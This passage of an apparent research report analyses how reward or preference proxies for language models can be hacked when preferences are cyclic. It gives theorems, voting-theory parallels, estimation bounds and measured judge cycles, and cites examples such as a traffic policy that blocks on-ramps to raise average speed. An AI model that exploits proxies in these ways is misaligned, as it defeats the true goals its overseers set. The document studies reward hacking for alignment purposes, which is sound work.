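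Steepest ascent is enough to produce the drift away from the centre shown in the table. The steepest direction, measured against the current policy, is at right angles to the line from the centre to that policy, so every step ends farther out (derived here). With very small steps, the drift is slow and the policy mostly circles.

### From three responses to four

Every non-trivial preference over three responses works like a rotation, with some point of the plane taking the place of u. Fishburn's symmetry condition describes this. The point lies inside the triangle if the responses form a cycle, and outside it or on its edge if they don't. In the latter case, all policies lie within a 180-degree angle as seen from the point, so no policies form a cycle. For additive margins, the point is infinitely far away and the lines of indifference are parallel.

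With four responses, policies can go in a circle even when one judge ranks the responses consistently. Suppose the judge always prefers *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *d*. The following path is also this report's own example.

| Step | Policy | Win rate against the policy before |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *a* 60%, *d* 40% | – |
| 1 | *a* 35%, *c* 65% | 50.5% |
| 2 | *b* 80%, *d* 20% | 52% |
| 3 | *a* 45%, *d* 55% | 50.5% |

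The judge approved every step, without noise or error, but the last policy gives the best response less often than the first policy and the worst response more often. Every reward function consistent with the judge's ranking gives the last policy a lower expected return than the first. In a direct contest, the last policy beats the first only 42.5 percent of the time.

Such paths can reach almost any policy. The relevant property is the rank of the table M, the number of its linearly independent columns, which is always even for a skew-symmetric table. Tables with additive margins have rank two, and so does any nonzero table for three responses.

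*Theorem (derived here). For one prompt, suppose that M has rank four or more. Then an improvement path joins any two policies that give every response a positive probability, apart from policies that tie with all others.*

1. *Every such policy lies on a small cycle.* Let q be the policy. Consider the changes d to its probabilities that add up to zero and satisfy d · Mq = 0, so that they bring neither a gain nor a loss against q. If φ(d, d') were zero for every two such changes, φ would vanish on a space only one dimension smaller than the space of all lists, which is possible only for rank two or less. So there are two such changes, a and b, with φ(b, a) > 0. Since q does not tie with everything, there is also a change v with v · Mq > 0. Now go from q to q + εa + δv, then to q + εb − δv, then back to q. The first and last steps each gain δ(v · Mq). The middle step gains about ε²φ(b, a)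 and gives up twice that amount. If δ is much smaller than ε², all three gains are positive.

2. *Neighbouring policies can reach each other.* The step that returns to q is a strict preference, so it survives any small enough change of its endpoint. From q one can therefore reach every policy close to q. In the same way, the first step away from q works from every policy close to it.

3. *Neighbourhoods link up.* Group together the policies that can reach each other. By step 2 each group is an open set. The policies in question form a single connected piece, because those that tie with everything fill a slice at least four dimensions smaller, too thin to divide it. A connected piece can't split into several open groups, so there is only one.

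The theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model whenever at least four responses have different scores. An identity found by Issai Schur shows that the determinant of their four-by-four table is a positive multiple of the product of the six squared margins. No margin is zero, so the rank is at least four. If the target is a win rate, even Bradley–Terry, the standard model of annotators' choices, allows an improvement path from a policy that nearly always gives the best response to one that nearly always gives the worst.

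The proof gives no bound on the length of the path, and its steps can be tiny. Near a given policy, a cycle whose steps have size ε has margins of order ε², so when ε is small a judge would need a very large number of comparisons to confirm that each step is an improvement. Path-hackability is also too easy to satisfy to be a useful warning, because the theorem implies that almost every non-additive preference is path-hackable against itself once there are four responses.

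### McKelvey's theorem on majority voting

Political scientists have known a similar result since McKelvey's 1976 paper, *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*. Voters choose by majority among policies that are points in a space, such as combinations of a tax rate and a defence budget, and each voter typically prefers points closer to his or her own ideal. The explanatory article *Intransitivities in Multidimensional Voting* states the theorem as follows: if no point is an equilibrium, all points of the space belong to one cycle. Someone who controls the order of the votes can then lead the majority from any point to any other.

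*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended this to voters with any continuous utilities, as long as no two voters have the same preferences in any neighbourhood. A path of majority votes still joins almost any two points, and it can end at a Pareto-dominated point, meaning that some other point is better for some voters and worse for none. The single judge's path from 60 percent *a* to 45 percent is the counterpart for policies, since it ends at a worse policy than it started from under any reading of the judge's ranking.

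The judge's cycles come entirely from comparing random outputs, whereas McKelvey's come from disagreement among voters. His 1976 theorem also requires that no equilibrium exists. Among policies, an unbeaten mixture always exists, but the cycles still spread through the rest of the space.

However, a path can exist without being likely. Feld, Grofman and Miller answered McKelvey by showing that an agenda-setter has less control over the outcome when a central region called the yolk is larger. It is much easier to move votes towards the centre than away from it, so plausible sequences of votes will probably end near the middle. This objection applies only partly to improvement paths in training. A training process may never find the judge's three steps, but in rock-paper-scissors plain steepest ascent moves outwards by itself.

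### Money pumps

The money pump, the objection to cyclic preferences mentioned earlier, also uses a path. In *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*, Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) describe Mr. S., who can be a full professor for $5,000, an associate professor for $5,500 or an assistant professor for $6,000. He prefers each rank to the next one down because the prestige matters more to him than $500, but he prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship because the extra $1,000 matters more than the prestige. His department head offers him one exchange after another, each for a small payment, and he accepts them all.

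Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, doubts that the story was originally about exploitation. He thinks it may only have illustrated that Mr. S. would regret any choice. He finds the standard version of the argument, from 1965, unconvincing as a proof of irrationality because it assumes *myopic choice*, in which the agent judges each offer as if it were the only one. An agent who knows all the offers in advance can see where they lead and decline. Gustafsson therefore develops versions that work against agents with foresight.

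The weak version is the relevant one for training, because step-by-step improvement is myopic by construction. Losses can add up without anyone charging a fee, because a strict preference leaves enough room that a slightly worse version of the preferred policy still beats the current one. In the judge's path, one trip around the circle moves 15 percentage points of probability from the best response to the worst.

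Fishburn objected, in a passage that Brandl and Brandt quote, that the money pump "applies transitive thinking" to an intransitive world. Preferences over money are transitive, and someone with cyclic preferences need not treat losing money as decisive. This is a fair defense of Mr. S., whose preferences among jobs are cyclic. It is less convincing for the judge, whose ranking of the responses is transitive and so measures the loss without an outside measure such as money.

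### What "optimal" and "worse" can still mean

Pásztor and colleagues write that when preferences form a cycle, optimality "becomes ill-defined because no single policy can dominate all others". Davidson and colleagues took much the same view of individuals. They define a rational choice as one to which no alternative is preferred, so Mr. S. has no rational choice, because whichever job he takes, he prefers another.

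Fishburn and Colaço Carr and colleagues keep the notion of an optimum. They count a policy as optimal if no other policy beats it, and such a policy always exists. This conflicts with the first position less than it seems to, because Mr. S. has three jobs to choose from and no lottery among them, while Colaço Carr and colleagues allow all mixtures. They also require only that an optimal policy never lose, whereas Pásztor and colleagues require that it win.

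Neither position settles the claim that optimizing the proxy lowered true value. That claim usually concerns policies that are not optimal in any sense. Training starts at one such policy and stops at another, and under the target's head-to-head relation the final policy beats the first, loses to it or ties with it. The claim is therefore well defined if it means that the final policy loses to the first under the target.

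When the target is cyclic, we can't describe training as a trend of improvement or decline. If training visits p₂, p₁ and p₀ in that order, each policy loses to the one before it, but p₀ beats p₂ with probability 0.528. The usual graph of reward hacking, in which true reward rises and then falls during training, needs a number for each policy, and a cyclic target doesn't provide one until someone chooses a score. Balduzzi and colleagues describe a similar difficulty, that agents should get stronger but it is unclear against whom.

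Whether a perfect proxy is safe also depends on what "optimizing" means. If it means reaching an unbeaten policy, a perfect proxy is safe (derived here), because an unbeaten policy does not lose to any policy, including the starting one. If it means repeatedly switching to a policy preferred to the current one, a perfect proxy can lead to a policy that loses to the starting one.

### Four repairs

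One repair is to compare only the end of training with its start. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* does this for rewards, defining a proxy as hackable if its optimal policy has a lower true return than the reference policy. With preferences, an unbeaten policy replaces the optimal one, and a perfect proxy is not hackable. But if training stops at a policy that another policy beats, whether the proxy counts as hackable depends on when training stops. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors path continues from p₂ to always rock and then to always paper, each of which beats the policy before it. The four policies after p₀ win, lose, tie and win against it, in that order. Always paper scores 54 percent against p₀, which is better than p₁ did, though scissors beats always paper nine times out of ten.

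Another option is to define improvement as an increase in one of the scores, which removes the distinction between pairs and paths. In the rock-paper-scissors table, both steps win head-to-head but lower the worst-case score, so a process that maximized that score would have rejected them. Using a score only to judge the results doesn't prevent circling if training still follows the win rate against the latest policy.

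A third repair keeps the preference but treats all policies in a cycle as tied. Policy p then counts as at least as good as q if they are the same policy or an improvement path leads from q to p. This relation, which social choice theorists call the transitive closure, is transitive but leaves almost no strict preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, all policies except the uniform one are tied, and the uniform one can't be compared with any other. By the theorem for rank four, nearly all pairs of full-support policies are also tied under Bradley–Terry win rates, so hardly any proxy could count as hackable. McKelvey likewise concluded in 1979 that his results on voting seem to rule out the transitive closure of majority preference as a useful rule for choosing.

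The merging can go too far even with only four options. In Brandl and Brandt's budget example, A beats D, D beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the merging treats all four proposals as equal, although 90 of the 100 delegates prefer A to D.

The most ambitious repair splits the margin into a transitive part and a cyclic part and keeps only the first. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that every skew-symmetric contest divides this way, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, apply the result to language models. Let f(y) be the average margin of y against all responses. Then

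M(y, y') = f(y) − f(y') + C(y, y'),

where C is whatever remains. Averaging both sides over y' shows that C averages to zero for every y, because skew-symmetry makes the average of f zero. A response's wins in the cyclic part therefore balance its losses. For a given way of averaging, the split is unique.

Keeping only f gives an ordinary reward, so improvement paths can no longer go in a circle. But f is the margin against a fixed opponent, the equal mixture of all responses, so it has the drawback described earlier. Listing one response twice changes f and gives a purely cyclic preference a transitive part.

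The name "cyclic part" is also misleading, because a preference can have a cyclic part without having any cycles. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) gives a family of examples with three items. In one of them, rescaled here, 70 percent of people prefer *a* to *b*, 70 percent prefer *b* to *c* and 60 percent prefer *a* to *c*, so the ranking is transitive. For these pairs, the transitive part has margins over one half of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, and the cyclic part has 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1. In this family, a cycle appears only when the cyclic part is more than twice as strong as the transitive part. The transitive part then still ranks *a* above *c*, although most people prefer *c* to *a*.

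The size of a preference's cyclic part also depends on the scale. Huang and colleagues split the log-odds into cyclic and non-cyclic parts, and on that scale Bradley–Terry preferences have no cyclic part. On the probability scale, Bradley–Terry preferences among three responses with scores 0, 1 and 2 have a cyclic part of about 2.7 percentage points per pair (derived here). Discarding the cyclic part of the log-odds can therefore be harmless when the target is an expected score, but by the earlier result on scalar rewards, it does not give a proxy that is unhackable when the target is a win rate.

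Huang and colleagues keep the cyclic part. Their preference model adds a scalar reward to a score computed from vectors, partly because vectors in a plane can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The whole cycle would have to lie within half a circle. With a small Gemma model, this combination reached 57.6 percent accuracy on a benchmark that asks for the best of four answers, compared with 56.4 for the better of two purely vector-based versions and 55.9 for a plain reward. But the two parts weren't fully separated. The vector score is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero, and in the trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the vector score probably carried some of the ranking as well.

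They then train a language model on a changing mixture of the two parts. In round t the transitive part has weight 1 + 1/√t and the cyclic part 1 − 1/√t, so the first round uses only the transitive part. In the third round, whose results they compare across benchmarks, the weights are about 1.58 and 0.42. These experiments therefore test training that gives the transitive part more weight than the full preference does.

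Their convergence theorem does concern the full preference, and it gives a way out of the circle without changing the definition. It guarantees that the *average* of all the policies produced approaches an unbeaten one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, although the latest policy may keep circling. The three policies in the rock-paper-scissors table show why averaging helps, even though no such algorithm produced them. An equal mixture of them has a worst-case win rate of 0.46, compared with 0.22 for p₂ alone.

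## Whether intransitivity makes hacking easier to trigger

Cycles make it unclear what counts as an improvement. They might also make a proxy and a target more likely to rank some pair of policies in opposite ways. Path-hackability can't be used to test this, because almost every non-additive preference is path-hackable, so the pair definition applies from here on. There are four separate questions: which proxies are safe in principle, how rare they are, how much data it takes to find one, and how often real preferences are cyclic.

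### Scalar proxies for a cyclic target

*A score s is unhackable against a cyclic target only if it gives all policies in each cycle the same score* (derived here). An unhackable s never ranks a policy above one that beats it. If *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, then s(a) ≥ s(b) ≥ s(c) ≥ s(a), so all three scores are equal. The same argument applies to longer cycles. The earlier dice policies are one example, where any reward that does not give all three the same expected return is hackable against their cycle.

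For a finite set of policies, this leads to a full description of the unhackable scores. Two policies belong to the same group if a chain of wins under the target leads from each to the other, so a policy on no cycle forms its own group. *A score is unhackable exactly when it is constant within each group and, whenever some policy in one group beats some policy in another, it ranks the first group at least as high as the second* (derived here). A score that breaks the first condition is hackable by the argument above, and one that breaks the second ranks a loser above a winner. A score that meets both is unhackable because a winner ties with a loser in its own group and scores at least as high as a loser in another group.

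If the target ranks five policies transitively with no ties, each policy is its own group. For each of the four adjacent pairs in the ranking, an unhackable score can either keep the target's order or tie the two policies. That gives 16 possible orderings, 15 of them non-trivial. If the top three policies instead form a cycle, there are three groups, and only three non-trivial orderings are unhackable. If a single cycle runs through all five policies, every non-trivial ordering is hackable. Brandl and Brandt's four budget proposals all lie on one cycle, so any score that puts A above D is hackable, despite the large majority for A.

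Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*: a reward that reproduces all the majority preferences among a set of responses exists if and only if those preferences contain no cycle. Reproducing every preference is a stronger requirement than being unhackable, which allows extra ties. The theorem requires that a response preferred by a majority have a higher reward, a condition they state just before their formal definition. The definition itself requires only the converse, that a higher reward imply a majority preference, and a constant reward satisfies this for any preferences.

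Cycles among responses matter less once policies can randomize freely, because non-additive margins alone make every non-trivial expected reward hackable. The grouping argument extends this to other kinds of score. The earlier theorem on improvement paths implies that when the target's table has rank four or more, all policies that give every response a positive probability belong to one group, except those that tie with all others. *Every unhackable score, linear or not, is therefore constant across that group* (derived here).

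In rock-paper-scissors, a proxy that scores the equal mixture 1 and every other policy 0 falls under the exception. It is non-trivial, and it is unhackable because no policy beats the mixture. But it is useless for training, because all other policies get the same score and so nothing directs training towards the mixture.

### A cycle in the proxy

Hackability is symmetric in the proxy and the target, so the same argument applies when the proxy is cyclic and the target is a score. *The pair is hackable unless the target gives every policy in the cycle the same score* (derived here).

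Checking the proxy for cycles requires no access to the target. If a preference model's answers about which of two cities has more people form a cycle, at least one answer must be wrong, whatever the true populations are. A cycle also puts a lower limit on the largest loss in true score from a single switch. Going once around a cycle of k policies returns the true score to its starting value, so at most k − 1 switches lower it, and together they must lower it by at least the gap between the best and worst policies in the cycle. At least one switch therefore loses at least 1/(k − 1) of that gap, which is half of it when k is three.

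*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of reasoning with two comparisons instead of three. A language model judges the same two summaries in both orders. The order can't change which summary is better, so if the model changes its verdict, one of its two verdicts was wrong, whatever the right answer is.

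However, a cycle is evidence of a fault only if the target is a score. If the target is a population whose majorities cycle, an accurate model of that population has the same cycle and is unhackable against it. Nor does the absence of cycles show that a judge is unhackable. A judge that always picked the longer summary would be transitive but still hackable against quality. This worry is realistic because in the data of Zarei and colleagues, the longer summary won about 74 percent of decided comparisons, and 57 percent after they had brought the summaries to the same length.

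### Counting random proxies

With three or more policies, allowing cycles makes a randomly chosen proxy and target more likely to be hackable. If neither has ties, they are unhackable only if they agree on every pair of policies. Two random rankings of n policies agree with probability 1/n!. If a coin flip decides each pair instead, which allows cycles, two random relations agree with probability 1/2^(n(n−1)/2), which is smaller when n ≥ 3.

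| Policies | Pairs | Two random rankings agree | Two random relations agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 8 |
| 4 | 6 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 64 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 in 120 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 10 | 45 | 1 in 3.6 million | 1 in 35 trillion |

Allowing cycles makes unhackable pairs of proxy and target rarer, but it does not make reversals more common. On average, the proxy reverses half of all pairs of policies whether or not cycles are allowed. Reversals cluster more in rankings, because moving one policy to the wrong end reverses several pairs at once, whereas a general relation can reverse any one pair without affecting the others. With three policies, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three reversals are 1/6, 2/6, 2/6 and 1/6 for rankings, and 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 and 1/8 for general relations. Complete agreement and complete disagreement are therefore both more likely for rankings.

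The ratio of the two probabilities, n!/2^(n(n−1)/2), is the chance that a random relation has no cycle. For three policies it is 3/4, so coin flips produce a cycle a quarter of the time. Liu and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Blin that gives the same formula for majority votes when a very large number of people each rank the responses at random, but that argument wrongly treats the majority contests as independent. With three responses, a random ranking puts *y₁* first or last two thirds of the time, so its two contests have a correlation of 1/3. As the number of voters grows, the probability that *y₁* beats both rivals approaches 1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π), or 30.4 percent. Each of the other two responses has the same probability of beating both its rivals, which leaves 8.8 percent for a cycle. This figure has long been known in social choice theory.

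Their own theorem doesn't depend on the formula. With three or more labelers who rank n responses at random, they prove that the chance of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This happens because larger sets of responses contain more triples that don't overlap and so behave independently. Three random rankings make a given triple cyclic with probability 1/18, and 100 responses contain 33 non-overlapping triples. The chance that none of the 33 is cyclic is only about 15 percent, and the chance of no cycle at all is lower still because most triples aren't among the 33. Yet the expected share of cyclic triples stays at 1/18 however many responses there are, so any particular triple is still unlikely to be cyclic.

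Real proxies are not random, because designers fit them to judgments from the target or something close to it. Such a proxy agrees with the target on far more than half of all pairs, and its errors tend to fall on similar comparisons. People don't rank responses at random either. Liu and colleagues defend assuming that they do for subjective questions on which opinions vary widely, but the assumption is hard to defend for a question about arithmetic. The counts are best read as a warning about the strict definition, because even a proxy that errs independently on one pair in a hundred agrees completely with its target only 64 percent of the time for 10 policies, and practically never for 100.

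### How much data each kind of model needs

The strongest argument that general preference models are easier to hack concerns estimation. Formenti and colleagues argue that a reward model pools labels across pairs, while a general model does not. The earlier comparison covered typical errors, but training can push a policy toward the largest error, so bounds on that error matter more here.

The bounds are for K responses to one prompt, with n labels for each pair. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of n labels can stray from its true value, and adding the failure probabilities over all the pairs, or all the responses, covers the worst of them. If M is the number of pairs and δ the accepted chance of failure, the bounds are

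- √(log(2M/δ) / 2n) for the general estimator, and
- √(2(K − 1) log(2K/δ) / nK²) for the reward estimator.

The first bound is larger by a factor of order √K. The figures below, computed from the two formulas, give the number of labels per pair that brings each bound below 0.1 with 95 percent confidence.

| Responses | General estimator | Reward estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 240 | 213 |
| 10 | 375 | 108 |
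| 100 | 610 | 17 |

With three responses, the two bounds differ by only 6 percent. With 100 responses, the general estimator needs about 3 million labels in total, while the reward estimator needs about 84,000.

One objection to this comparison is that Formenti and colleagues, who call their argument heuristic, assume a scalar truth, which is the case most favourable to rewards. An actual preference model is also a neural network that shares what it learns across pairs, so it doesn't estimate each one from scratch. A weaker objection is that the comparison uses upper bounds, and a higher upper bound doesn't prove a larger error. It is weaker because the typical errors in this set-up differ by nearly the same factor.

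If the true preferences form a cycle, the general estimator can be more accurate than a scalar model. Suppose each of three responses beats the next with a margin of 0.1, or 60 percent of votes. The margins of any scalar model add up to zero around the cycle, so at least one of them is zero or negative and is off by at least 0.1, however much data there is. With 240 labels per pair, the general bound, which doesn't need the scalar assumption, guarantees with 95 percent confidence that the general estimator gets all three winners right. For margins of 0.02, the same guarantee takes about 6,000 labels per pair. With fewer labels, a scalar model that gives the three responses equal scores may well be closer to the truth.

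A scalar fit can also be permanently wrong even when the preferences contain no cycle. In an example from Xing (2026), *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but annotators find the flaw in C easy to see next to B and hard to see next to A. With one choice of numbers, A beats B and C with 60 percent of votes each, and B beats C with 88 percent. Every majority favors the better option, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to unlimited labels ranks B above A, because B's large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A. A general model would predict the right winners but also reproduce the distorted margins, which are enough to make it hackable once policies can randomize.

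### A response that nobody compared

Both kinds of model have to estimate preferences for responses that are missing from the data, and training can exploit estimates that are too favourable. A common defence is pessimism, which trains the policy against the least favourable preferences that fit the data. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* (Gupta, Fisch and colleagues, 2025) shows that this defence can go wrong for pairwise preferences. In its example, *y₁* always beats *y₂*, and the data contain no comparisons involving *y₃*.

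Suppose the policy gives the three responses with probabilities a, b and c. If the opponent gives *y₃*, in the worst case *y₃* beats both other responses, and the policy's win rate is c/2. If the opponent gives *y₁*, in the worst case *y₁* beats *y₃*, and the win rate is a/2. Against *y₂*, the worst-case win rate is a + b/2. The highest win rate the policy can guarantee is only 25 percent, at a = c = 1/2, so the cautious policy gives the untested response, *y₃*, half the time.

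With rewards, pessimism has the opposite effect, because an untested response gets a low score and the policy avoids it. As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues propose restricting the opponent to responses that the data cover. In the example, the policy then always gives *y₁*.

The example works even with transitive preferences, although the paper attributes the problem to the non-transitivity of general preferences. Of the three responses, *y₃* is best in the first case and *y₁* is best in the second, and both cases are transitive rankings. Allowing only transitive preferences would leave every worst case unchanged, and therefore the answer too (derived here). The problem arises because the opponent can use an untested response. The paper's experiments fit this reading, since its pessimistic training resisted overoptimization with both a general preference model and a scalar reward. An existing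 method that used a preference model without pessimism reached a similar win rate on a helpful-assistant task, but its responses were much longer and more idiosyncratic.

### Cycles among responses

Direct evidence on cycles comes mostly from studies of language models used as judges. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had a judge compare every pair of answers from three models to the same instruction, in both orders. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, used eight summaries of each of 30 documents. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions. Zarei and colleagues compared four summaries of each of 200 news articles and counted a set of three only if the judge picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs.

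| Study | Judge | Share of triples that are non-transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4–8% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 21–23% |
| Gupta and Kumar | Four models, judging coherence | 0.8–4.1% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| *LFQA-HP-1M* | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| Zarei and colleagues | Four models, two prompt layouts | 0–1.7% |

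Coin flips would produce cycles 25 percent of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was hardly better than chance. The order of the answers affected at least one of its comparisons on more than 96 percent of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo had some cycles even where order made no difference, so position bias doesn't explain all of them. Its cycles were most common when the three models being compared were about equally good. Where a true quality score exists, many cycles therefore probably show only that the judge reversed small differences in quality.

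The stricter count by Zarei and colleagues suggests that cycles are rare once order effects are gone. Across eight combinations of judge and layout, they found 13 cycles in 2,032 usable triples. But between 54 and 85 percent of triples dropped out because swapping the order changed the preferred summary on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, a far larger inconsistency than the cycles. Reducing order effects does not necessarily reduce cycles. Xu and colleagues found that asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased non-transitivity.

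Many prompts can contain a cycle even when only a small share of triples is cyclic. Each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, and Gupta and Kumar found at least one cycle in 33 to 67 percent of documents, depending on the judge and the criterion. On the worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic for Mistral-Small; the maximum possible for eight summaries is 20. The 57 percent that Pásztor and colleagues reported is also a share of prompts, not triples, so we can infer little from it about how common cyclic triples were.

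The cycles are harder to interpret. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven models compare every pair of 50 items, using four wordings and showing each pair in both orders. Asked whom a runaway car should sacrifice, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. They rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from one ranking plus independent noise for nearly every model and task. They suggest that a model has several consistent rankings and that mixing them produces the inconsistency, much as a divided electorate can produce a voting cycle.

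Their test is stricter than a search for cycles. If *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, it requires *a* to beat *c* at least as often as the higher of those two win rates. Preferences can fail the test without forming a cycle, as when *a* beats *b* 70 percent of the time, *b* beats *c* 70 percent of the time, and *a* beats *c* only 60 percent of the time. A cycle would also mean different things in different tasks. Two of the tasks involved comparing cities by population and isotopes by half-life, where a cycle would prove an error. In moral dilemmas, a cycle might reflect a real conflict of values.

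Majority cycles among people's judgments of the same responses are harder to measure, because each pair of responses needs many votes. Data sets labelled "cyclic" don't necessarily show how often these cycles occur. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) constructs one that contains only cycles, by changing the criterion from one pair to the next, for example from honesty to helpfulness. Its purpose is to test whether a model can represent a cycle.

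### Cycles among policies

People have compared whole language models much more often, and these comparisons concern policies. Policies can form a cycle when their responses don't, as the dice policies do, and cycles on single prompts can cancel when a contest averages over many prompts. A cycle on one prompt always gives a cycle among three policies that differ only on that prompt, but it's possible that nobody will ever train those policies.

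*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports a cycle among three of 20 models in 33,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous answers. The cycle could be noise, because each pair of models had about 174 comparisons on average, enough to estimate a win rate only to within 7 or 8 percentage points. Three evenly matched models would appear to form a cycle a quarter of the time by chance. *Game Arena* (2026) shows noise producing cycles among models in the game Werewolf, where they appeared in small subsets of the games and vanished in the full data.

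Later votes from the same website show no cycle at the top. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* computed the unbeaten mixture from the pooled votes, and it contained only one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the leading models had formed a cycle, and no other model beat them all, the mixture would have contained at least three models. This method would not detect cycles among lower-ranked models.

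Xing tested whether 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of models fit Bradley–Terry, under which the log-odds around any closed loop of models add up to zero. The sums differed from zero by more than sampling noise would explain (p = 0.008). This is a weaker violation than a majority cycle. No scalar reward can reproduce such win rates exactly, but a single ranking could still agree with every majority. The deviation could also come from annotators' uneven attention, in which case a general preference model that fits it would reproduce their oversights as well as their preferences.

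Xu and colleagues found the same combination with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. Among 20 models, they found no majority cycles when they averaged over both orders, and only rare ones when they assigned the order at random. But when they ranked the models by win rate against a fixed opponent, using each of the 20 in turn, only 20 percent of the models kept the same place in all 20 rankings. Scores against different opponents can therefore reverse each other even when there is no majority cycle among the models.

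## Definitions that tolerate some reversals, and what has been measured

Nearly every proxy is hackable under the strict definition. Later definitions compare fewer policies or ignore small reversals, which also makes them easier to test.

### The reference policy as a baseline

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, judge a proxy relative to a reference policy (μ here), which describes how the system behaves before optimization. The proxy reward must correlate positively with the true reward on the states and actions that μ visits. This condition excludes rewards that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed. Hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true return than μ. The proxy is hackable if this happens for some policy that maximizes the proxy return.

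One of their examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward penalizes total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. When the autonomous cars drive as people do, higher speeds are correlated with shorter commutes. A policy trained to maximize average speed learns to block the on-ramps, which keeps highway traffic fast while the cars on the ramps wait indefinitely.

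The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher is better. The penalty in the last column keeps the trained policy close to μ.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy alone | Trained with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
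| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

Training on the proxy alone led to hacking in all five tasks. The last column is optimistic because it shows results for the penalty type and strength that gave the highest true reward, and designers who can't observe the true reward can't choose a penalty that way. For the language model, the "true" reward was a larger reward model rather than human judgment. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a policy on this larger model because enough optimization could hack it too.

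### The same definition for preferences

To restate the first condition, draw two responses y and y' independently from μ and correlate the proxy's margin M₁(y, y') with the target's margin M₂(y, y'). Swapping the responses flips both signs, so both margins average zero and the correlation is

ρ = E[M₁M₂] / √(E[M₁²] · E[M₂²]),

where E is the average over such draws.

*For additive margins, this equals the correlation between the two rewards* (derived here). If M₁ = r₁(y) − r₁(y') and M₂ = r₂(y) − r₂(y'), multiplying out gives E[M₁M₂] = 2 Cov(r₁, r₂), because y and y' are independent. Similarly, E[M₁²] = 2 Var(r₁) and E[M₂²] = 2 Var(r₂), so the factors of two cancel.

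If the target is not additive, no scalar reward can reach a correlation of 1. The target's margin splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part, as in the earlier decomposition but with averages taken under μ. The highest correlation a scalar reward can reach is the square root of the transitive part's share of E[M₂²] (derived here). With a Bradley–Terry target, scores of 0, 1 and 2, and a μ that gives each response equally often, the score itself is hackable under the strict definition, but its correlation with the win rates is 0.996. In rock-paper-scissors with a uniform μ, every scalar reward has a correlation of zero, so none qualifies as a proxy.

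The second condition becomes φ₂(p, μ) < 0, meaning the optimized policy p wins less than half its contests against μ under the target. For additive margins, this is the original condition, J₂(p) < J₂(μ). The condition compares only p and μ, so it applies whether or not the target has cycles.

A definition must also specify which policy counts as optimized. For a scalar proxy, it is a policy with the highest expected reward. For a preference proxy, it could be an unbeaten policy, the policy that does best against μ, or the Leader in the Stackelberg game of Pásztor and colleagues. With a perfect proxy, neither of the first two can lose to μ, but the Leader can. In that paper's population of three types of people, the Leader always gives A, although 60 percent of people prefer C to A. If μ gives C 90 percent of the time and A and B 5 percent each, the Leader wins only about 42 percent of contests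 against μ, so optimizing a perfect proxy counts as hacking if the Leader is taken as the optimized policy.

Ordinary reward models do better under this definition than under the strict one. *If a Bradley–Terry model is fitted to unlimited comparisons of responses from μ, and μ gives every response available to the policy with nonzero probability, then maximizing the fitted reward never produces a policy that loses to μ* (derived here). Munos and colleagues proved that such a model ranks responses by their true win rate against μ. These win rates average one half over the responses from μ, so the highest is at least one half. The result holds even for cyclic targets, against which every non-trivial scalar reward is strictly hackable. If maximizing a Bradley–Terry reward does produce a policy that loses to μ, the cause must be something else, such as too little data or responses that μ hardly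 ever gives.

### How far a policy can safely move

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the true return of a policy that stays near μ. It carries over to preferences because a margin against a fixed opponent is an ordinary reward. Let f₁(y) and f₂(y) be the margins of response y against μ under the proxy and the target, let σ₁ and σ₂ be their standard deviations under μ, and let ρ now be the correlation between f₁ and f₂, assumed positive. For one prompt,

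φ₂(p, μ)/σ₂ ≥ (1/ρ) · [φ₁(p, μ)/σ₁ − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)],

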